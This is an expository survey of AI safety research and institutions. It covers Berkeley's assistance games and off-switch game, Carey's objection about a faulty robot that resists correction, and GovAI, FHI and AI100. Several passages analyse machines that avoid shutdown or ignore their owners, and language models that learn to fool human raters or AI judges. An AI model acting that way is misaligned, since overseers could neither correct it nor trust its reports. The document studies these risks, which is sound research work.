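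*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook. An engineer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The robot's reasoning is sound, but the engineer wanted a clean floor and rewarded the act of cleaning instead.

Russell argued in *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) that people already live with this problem on a large scale. Social media companies built systems to maximise engagement, roughly the attention users give to a site, and he blames these systems for pushing people toward extremes. Researchers disagree about the size of that effect. The example was still useful to Russell because it requires no superintelligent machine, so it might persuade people who found Bostrom's scenarios remote.

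A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, as Bostrom had argued. Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine can't achieve its objective once it is off.

Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is uncertain what they prefer, and it uses their behaviour as evidence of their preferences. The machine does not adopt these preferences. For example, a robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

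### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it must learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop, means working out someone's goals by watching what they do. In the cooperative form, the person knows that the machine is learning and can help it.

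The game runs as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting situation s and the person's preferences, written θ. The person sees both. The machine sees s and knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. The person and the machine each choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. The actions produce a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which counts equally for both players. Here a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's.
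4. The situation changes, and they choose again.

Both players try to maximise the expected total reward,

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_Hₜ, a_Rₜ; θ)],

where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since the two players share one reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either of these as a goal.

An example about office supplies shows how teaching a job can differ from doing it well. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the true value of θ is 0.51.

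An expert working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert learns only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the person values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

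Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting like a lone expert is not generally the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects an expert. They found the same in a simulated navigation task. When the demonstrator took the most efficient route, the robot learned where the greatest reward was and little else. It formed a better estimate of the rewards when the demonstrator detoured to visit both valuable places.

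The game is also easier to solve than most games with hidden information, in which each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here θ is the only hidden information, so the machine can base its choice on the current situation and its current beliefs about θ, and ignore the history that led to them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

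The basic game has only one person. With many people, a designer must decide how to weigh conflicting preferences, and the machine may have to deal with people who exaggerate theirs to get their way. The economist John Harsanyi proved a classic theorem about combining individuals' preferences into a group's, and Russell's team has extended it to people who also disagree about the facts. That helps with one part of the problem, but the question of how much each person should count is both moral and mathematical.

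### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The owner knows which is true and never makes a mistake. The machine's choices are worth:

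- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the owner: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because the owner blocks the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The machine accepts the off switch without a special rule of obedience because it expects the owner to use it only when that is the better outcome.

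This works only if the owner's decision carries information. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would do better to go ahead.

Real owners fall somewhere between perfect judgement and a coin toss. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e.

This beats acting only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a model of human error in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The owner allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. If β is 10, the owner in the example wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the harmful one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the machine still waits.

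Whether the machine waits also depends on how much it has left to learn. If it becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5 − 10.5e, so the machine waits only if the owner errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it was often reasonable for a machine not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine far more capable than people might come to see adults in much the same way, and it would then stop deferring just when its owners most needed it to. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stressed that a machine cannot always trust the person to be rational.

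Garber and colleagues proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that when a machine and its owner know different things, always deferring to the owner may not be best, even if both are perfectly rational. For example, a machine might be able to tell harmless jobs from doubtful ones but be unable to explain the difference to its owner, who has information that matters only for the doubtful jobs. If the machine always waits for the owner's decision, the owner has to treat all its proposals alike and will sometimes stop a harmless one. The two do better if the machine asks about doubtful jobs and does the harmless ones without asking. Better communication would solve this case, but people may not be able to understand everything that a very capable machine knows.

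### Carey's objection

All these arguments assume that the machine has a correct model of what people might want and is unsure only about the details. With support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researcher Ryan Carey studied what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the model itself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in one robot out of ten, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that robot calculates 2 + 52θ and expects to gain either 2 or 54.

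The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever its owner tells it. The owner's orders can change its beliefs about θ, but both values of θ make the risky action look better than the safe one. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the owner's average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the owner loses on average, however wisely they give orders. An off switch the robot can ignore does not help, because the faulty robot calculates a payoff of 2 or 54 for the risky action and 0 for stopping.

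Carey then tried several repairs:

- Engineers force the robot to stop when told to. The owner can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the switch works, it will.
- Engineers reward the robot heavily for stopping. The working robots then shut themselves down too, and the owner gets nothing.
- Engineers pay the robot exactly what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

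Carey concluded that an off switch should depend on a small, separate piece of software that engineers can check thoroughly, and that the switch should work even if the rest of the system has serious errors.

One reply is that Carey's robot is uncertain about the value of θ but should also be uncertain about the formula. If it allowed for a wrong sign, it could treat an order to stop as evidence of a fault, and might obey. Carey answered that engineers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities would take far too much computation.

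Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley had already suggested a more practical safeguard. The machine obeys for a trial period while it tests how well its model predicts the orders it receives, and it continues to obey if the predictions are poor. Carey found a gap in this too, because a robot that cannot tell two actions apart might predict its orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action.

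People at the centre took the objection seriously. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and David Krueger cite Carey for the point that a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty has the wrong form. Russell says in his 2022 report that machines built on the new principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and a correct model is one of them.

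The objection limits what the theorem guarantees, but it does not favour the standard model, since a machine with a fixed and mistaken objective would resist its owner too. Carey thought it quite feasible to include a verified off switch in an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, giving the machine a small set of separate objectives, including a penalty for any move that permanently removes future options. It proves that these objectives guarantee obedience to shutdown in a version of the off-switch game. Someone still has to program them correctly, but they are much simpler than a full account of human preferences.

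### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only for very small problems, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. All of the researchers worked at Berkeley, and the centre's Open Philanthropy grant helped pay for the research.

They used a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The assistant can do some tasks with little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its edges, but it needs to know a lot about the plan to decorate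 the house.

A popular reinforcement learning method called PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then adapted AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's Go program, to separate guessing the goal from choosing an action. Their program predicts which blocks the person wants and what the person will do next, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

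In tests, a simulated person working alone finished 71% of the house with 200 block actions. Together, the person and the assistant finished 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the person needed only 158 block actions.

The assistant learned by practising with simulated people, so the simulations had to behave like real people. Simulated builders that only maximised their score worked much faster than the volunteers and predicted the volunteers' actions badly. Builders that only imitated recorded play made small errors that accumulated, and they finished too little. The best builders combined planning with imitation of five volunteers recorded by the researchers in 18 sessions.

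Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real players, who each built the same house several times with different kinds of help. Players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. With the assistant, they needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone. The assistant could learn from corrections. After it had built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The theory predicts this behaviour, since the assistant treats the player's actions as evidence about the plan. But human preferences are rarely as precise or fixed as a Minecraft plan.

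### Assistance games and language models

Companies have trained most chatbots by a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the model to produce answers that score well. This has made chatbots far more useful, but people rate answers by how good they look, so a model can earn a high score by misleading the rater. The usual method also rates one reply at a time, so it does little to reward a model for asking a question now to give a better answer later.

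In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person gets what they wanted. Fooling the person brings no reward, and a good question can increase the reward later in the conversation. In the off-switch example, the machine's expected reward is 4 if it acts at once and 8 if it first consults an owner who never errs, so it should ask as long as the time and annoyance of the question reduce the reward by less than 4.

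The Minecraft study offers some indirect evidence for this approach. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant to imitate an expert human helper, much as companies teach a language model to imitate good answers before training it on ratings. This assistant built only 3% of the house in simulation, and players rated it 1.7 out of 5. The researchers did not test full training on human feedback, because raters would struggle to judge an action, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

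They also sketched how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. This would remove the reward for fooling the user. The assistant might still learn to fool the judge, and a systematic mistake in the judge's standards would be the kind of fault Carey described.

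Research in 2026 has worked out parts of this plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a system for agents built on language models. REVOIR uses ordinary sentences to represent what the user might want, and it weighs the benefit of asking for clarification. The experiments used a language model in place of the human user, so they don't show how well the system handles people who answer vaguely or change their minds.

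Other work deals with the limits of what an assistant can learn from behaviour. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its user prefers red blocks or has no preference between red and blue. A user who prefers red always picks red, and a user with no preference picks it half the time. After seeing the user pick one red block, the assistant can be only two-thirds sure that the user prefers red, even if the user is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that such a limit appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

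The user and the assistant can solve this problem by reasoning about each other. A user with no preference can pick blue to avoid a misunderstanding, and an assistant that expects this can conclude that a user who picks red prefers it. The lesson is the same as in the paperclip example, but this game needs only one round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games with many rounds, in which the assistant learns from the reward after each one. The assistant never finds out what its other choices would have earned, which makes learning slower.

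### The centre's other work and its people

By April 2022, the centre had grown to nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, according to Russell. Its members published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, many of them unrelated to assistance games. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, led the creation of a test of general knowledge and reasoning that became one of the most widely used measures of language models.

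Another group trained a program to beat Go systems that were stronger than any human player. It won with a strategy that Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called silly and said no human would fall for. The result supported one of the centre's main arguments, that good average performance does not show that a system will behave well in unusual situations.

The centre has also tried to influence policy. Its members advised on draft laws in the United States and the European Union, and Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist there, co-wrote a brief on social media algorithms for a case before the US Supreme Court. The 2023 report credits Russell with getting recommender systems, which choose what users see online, into the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. A draft of the Act included them in that category, but the final law left them out.

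Open Philanthropy had hoped the centre would draw people into the field, and it has done this well. CHAI's *Our People* page lists 22 former members, though some entries are several years old. Seven are listed as working at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, including Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind and Sam Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Five are listed as professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another five are listed at non-profit safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, directed by former student Hendrycks, and FAR AI, founded by another former student, Adam Gleave.

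The companies that hired these people mostly train their models by methods other than Russell's, so the centre has probably had more influence through the people it trained than through assistance games. However, some of them would have worked on AI safety anyway.

The centre's annual workshop reflects the same broadening. The organisers invited about 250 people to the tenth workshop, held from 4 to 7 June 2026 at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute had met in 2017. The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) suggested 15 topics. One covered both assistance games and human-AI collaboration, and the others included safeguards for language models, the inner workings of AI systems, formal verification and governance.

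Russell has also helped set up a wider professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name refers to both AI safety and AI ethics, two communities that the institutes founded a decade earlier had often kept separate.

In October 2026 Russell told the technology news site The Information that perfect alignment was unattainable. He spoke after OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra because it feared that the model's goals did not match human interests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regretted introducing the term value alignment in 2014 because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, and that engineers could finish aligning a system and then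 leave it running.

This was less of a reversal than it sounds. The machine in an assistance game is useful and safe because it does not know exactly what people want, and it has to keep learning for as long as it works with them. But Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors had presented the game in 2016 as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, so the centre had helped to popularise the phrase. Russell also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development. He wanted governments to certify AI models before companies could release them, as they certify passenger aircraft.

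## The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI. It developed within Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, left the university in 2021, and had 40 full-time staff by the end of 2025. Russell's group at Berkeley works on designing machines that people can control. GovAI's researchers ask what would lead a company or government to use such a design when a rival might get ahead by skipping it.

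### From a research grant to a centre

GovAI's origins go back to the largest award in the 2015 grants round, $1.5 million for an Oxford-Cambridge centre. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the award under Bostrom's name, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the sum as £1 million, about the same at that year's exchange rate. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the resulting Strategic AI Research Centre. Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016) reproduces its plan, which was to develop policies for very capable AI before anyone built it, whereas governments had made policy on nuclear fission only after the technology was in use.

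By September 2016 the centre's researchers had written about whether AI developers should share their work openly and what the history of the atomic bomb could teach them. One of them, Carrick Flynn, was also helping Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, to set up a research group on the global politics of AI. That group and its successors became GovAI:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Strategic AI Research Centre, Oxford and Cambridge |
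| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group, Yale |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program, Oxford |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI, within the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2021 | Departure from Oxford to become a non-profit |

Accounts of GovAI's age differ because its work began in 2016 but the centre took its present name in 2018. Its website says that Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 and names the Yale group and the Oxford programme as predecessors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) dates the work from 2016. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI's director says it began ten years ago, which must refer to the Yale group.

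### Dafoe's research agenda

In August 2018, Dafoe published the centre's research agenda, *AI Governance*, which describes the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". In the agenda, AI safety covers the technical question of how to build a system, while governance covers the institutions around it and whether the people who build and use AI have the incentives, time and training to do so well.

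Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading AI company that expects to develop a system with superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in hacking, persuasion or AI research. The company does not know which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to have advice ready for the company, and for governments that might otherwise start a race.

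The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe compared to the problems of building a new city:

- The technical landscape covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve and how hard it is to make safe. A city's planners likewise need to know the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers the competing interests of companies, governments and the public, including surveillance, unemployment and arms races. A city's developers and residents also want different things.
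- Ideal governance covers the values and institutions that people would choose if they could cooperate, much like a master plan for the city.

The technical part matters to the other two because governments need to know how much warning they will get. Dafoe illustrated this with a simple model in which the scarcest input limits progress:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z).

Suppose the weakest of three inputs limits AI progress, and the quality of the algorithms is at level 2, data at 7 and computing power at 8. Progress is then stuck at 2. If a discovery raises algorithm quality to 9, progress jumps to 7, because the data and computing power were already there. Dafoe called such an unused reserve an overhang. A government that watched only what AI could do would get no warning of the jump. In practice, developers can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, so progress is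 usually smoother.

Dafoe named four possible sources of catastrophe. AI could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove, or help start a war between great powers. People could build systems more capable than themselves whose goals do not match human values. Competition could also force everyone to gradually sacrifice what they care about to keep pace.

All four are externalities, harms that fall on people who did not cause them. A company that skips safety work gains most of the benefit of finishing first but bears only a small part of the risk, so market competition alone will not correct the problem. Dafoe concluded that the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. That seems too strong, since good institutions can give engineers more time to make advanced AI safe but cannot guarantee that the engineers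 will succeed.

Dafoe wrote for people who already prioritized extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, and he mostly left smaller harms aside. The agenda was also a list of questions with few answers. According to Kumar, Jade Leung, then a researcher at GovAI, said the team did not yet have policy recommendations solid enough for governments to act on.

### What Americans thought in 2018

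One question on the agenda was how public opinion would affect regulation. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause and whom they trusted to manage AI. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people in June 2018 and chose 2,000 to match the population in age, gender, race and education. According to GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

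In the full results, which GovAI published as a separate report, 82% of respondents thought that robots and AI needed careful management. More supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%). Only 31% supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and 27% were opposed. About 34% expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible extinction. About 26% expected them to be good.

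Respondents gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. These are closer to the concerns of the AI ethics institutes than to Dafoe's worst cases, although his worst cases also include surveillance. Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI, 49% had as much in the US military, and Facebook ranked last.

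The survey also included an experiment in which people who first read about the dangers of an AI arms race with China were slightly less likely to support more spending on military AI. A nationalist message and a message about AI's threat to humanity had no measurable effect. The latter result was discouraging for anyone who hoped to change policy by warning the public about extinction, though a short text in a survey is a weak test of the possible effects of years of news coverage.

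The typical respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would reach this level by 2028. In another survey, which Dafoe cited in the agenda, AI researchers had given about a 10% chance that AI would be better than every human at every task within a decade, which is a harder standard. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". They planned larger surveys in Europe and China with a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which donors had set up in 2017.

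### Leaving the university

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. GovAI could remain a university centre only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Its staff chose to leave the university. They also expected less administration outside it, and most of GovAI's members already worked at other institutions. A freeze on hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute, begun the year before, probably made leaving more attractive, though the announcement did not mention it.

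Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, became acting director. Dafoe stayed on as president of GovAI while heading DeepMind's team on long-term strategy and governance. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided temporary fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status of its own. GovAI seems to have become fully independent only in 2024, since it called 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

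Open Philanthropy remained the main funder. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes awards of up to £13.4 million over three years from 2018, and the governance programme was among the largest uses of the money. After the move, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years for research and training. By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million in total, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000.

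Open Philanthropy's listed grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025 total about $13 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million. So although leaving Oxford freed GovAI from the university's rules, it also made GovAI heavily dependent on one donor.

### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's former host, did not recover from the freeze. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed the following April. Staff blamed the faculty and told Ough that they had once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account. In 2020 a donor offered to pay for an expansion of the institute's COVID-19 forecasts, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept.

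The faculty, for its part, complained that the institute's staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system. It also had to keep paying for a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. These lapses were minor, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 the senior researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty.

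The institute and Oxford's philosophers also valued different things. Philosophers at Oxford advance by publishing in respected journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might change the world and hired more non-philosophers than philosophers. In a history quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compares the institute to a colourful fish that grew too big for its hole in the reef.

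In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email that contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then concluded in August that he was not racist and that his apology was sincere. The episode damaged the institute's reputation and left it without a working director for months. The institute was already in trouble, however, because the faculty had frozen hiring more than two years earlier.

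Oxford has given little explanation for closing the institute. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had made the decision "after such consideration". According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied that the closure was connected with the email. Bostrom complained of "pressure to conform" in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The most likely explanation combines both sides' accounts: the faculty made the institute's work very difficult, and the institute did too little to keep the faculty's goodwill. GovAI had avoided the worst of this by leaving in 2021.

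### GovAI in London and Washington

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, and in October it began its first fellowship in Washington. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17 during the year, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. The three-month fellowships pay people to carry out a supervised research project. GovAI reports 74 fellows for 2025 in one place and 81 in another. By either count, fewer than one in 200 of the 18,000 applications succeeded. Another group of fellows worked in Britain from January to April 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

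The centre's research now covers some ordinary economic questions as well as extreme risks. One study found that data centres would cost about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, so low costs probably do not explain why American companies want to build them there. In a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks.

Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism, published in December 2025, is closer to GovAI's original subject. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments cannot tell from a test score how many lives are at risk. Righetti tried to connect the two using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

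Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or from about one epidemic every 670 years to one a century. Righetti estimated that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Most years would have no deaths from such an attack, but dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85% chance gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

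Righetti valued the extra harm at about $100 billion a year, which lets officials compare it with the cost of prevention. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the harm would be worth about $10 billion a year. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption about the extra 10 people in every 100, which is not a measurement of any existing model. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain. Their agreement is only modest support because they worked from the same scarce evidence.

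### Training people for the institutions it studies

Former fellows and visiting researchers have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. GovAI's staff also advise AI companies on their safety policies, and its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models. GovAI therefore advises and trains people for some of the organisations it studies. This creates a risk of corporate capture, in which research or regulation is bent toward the interests of the companies it concerns. For example, a fellow who hopes to work at DeepMind has a reason to soften criticism of the company, even if nobody asks them to.

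A commenter on the 2021 announcement raised a related objection, asking how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies with a DeepMind employee as co-leader. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that it did not want people from industry, government or academia to form a majority of the board. It added that its policy work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. This last point is not very reassuring, because researchers who avoid such judgements may also avoid the ones that companies would dislike. Dafoe is no longer listed among GovAI's leaders or board members. None of the five board members is listed as working for an AI company. One of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to lead the Strategic AI Research Centre in 2015.

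GovAI argues that it should train these people because the institutions making decisions about AI, especially governments, have too few staff who understand it. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it, so trained officials can make a government more independent of the industry. Leung, for example, had become the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the British prime minister's AI adviser by November 2025. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, but this figure does not separate government jobs from company ones.

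The argument is weaker for people who join companies, because their influence there depends on how much their employers let them change. But GovAI has continued to publish work that could be inconvenient for those employers. In 2025 its researchers criticised safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model, and proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies keep their safety commitments.

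## Stanford's One Hundred Year Study and the Partnership on AI

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) and the Partnership on AI mainly bring people together, and do much less research than GovAI or the Berkeley centre. Stanford University began hosting AI100 in 2014, and the study's panels assess the state of AI about every five years. The Partnership began in September 2016, when several large technology companies promised to develop good practice together and with outside organisations. Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research laboratory, helped start both.

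### Why the study is to last a century

Horvitz had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American professional society for AI researchers. In 2008 and 2009 he organised a panel of its members on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar eight years before the Future of Life Institute did. Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, but they wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly. The panel's questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme, which became AI100.

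Experts who make a forecast usually move on before anyone can check it, and a later group starts again with different questions. A long programme can put the same questions to successive panels, so readers can see which answers changed and where the earlier experts went wrong. Horvitz said in the founding announcement that it was hard to foresee all the opportunities and problems, so "we need to create an enduring process". At one report every five years, starting in 2016, the study would produce 20 reports by 2111.

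Horvitz and his wife, Mary, gave Stanford an endowment to pay for the study. Stanford's announcement did not include the amount, but the study is probably cheap to run because the people who write its reports have jobs elsewhere. An endowment also suits a century-long study, which would be unlikely to last if it had to keep looking for its next grant, as the Future of Humanity Institute did for much of its early life.

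A standing committee of AI researchers and social scientists manages the study and frames the questions. About every five years, it recruits a separate panel to write the report. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, now chairs the committee, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) administers the study.

Horvitz sat on the first standing committee while working for Microsoft, which later became one of the largest investors in AI. The endowment reduces the risk of influence because the donor can't threaten to withhold the next payment. The division between committee and panel also helps, though the committee still chooses the panel. Most of the possible authors also have some connection with the industry, which no funding arrangement can change.

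Horvitz's founding memorandum listed 18 subjects, including privacy, democracy, war, crime and loss of control of AI systems. It covered near-term and long-term concerns before most of the specialised institutes existed.

### Three panels on very capable machines

The three reports give quite different impressions of the danger from very capable AI.

| Report | Chair | Panel | View of the danger |
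|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) | Peter Stone, University of Texas at Austin | 17 people | No imminent threat to humankind |
| *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) | Michael Littman, Brown University | 17 people | The pressing dangers come from misuse of and misplaced trust in existing systems |
| *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) | Michael Wooldridge, University of Oxford | 12 people | Some risks once thought to be science fiction are emerging |

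Stone's panel looked at life in a typical North American city in 2030 in eight areas, including transport, health care and policing. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built a machine with its own long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to soon. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but it did not address Bostrom's argument, since he had not claimed that the danger was imminent. The panel was more concerned that fear and misunderstanding would delay useful technology. It also advised governments to hire people who understood AI, a shortage that GovAI's fellowships later tried to address.

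In 2021 Littman's panel answered 12 questions that the committee intended later panels to answer again. Asked about the most pressing dangers of AI, the panel named the belief that technology can solve any social problem, the use of statistics about groups to decide what justice requires for an individual, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* summarised the findings by saying that AI had reached a turning point and that people had to pay attention to its everyday uses and its abuse. The AI ethics institutes had the same concerns. The panel thought that machines with the full range of human abilities were still a long way off.

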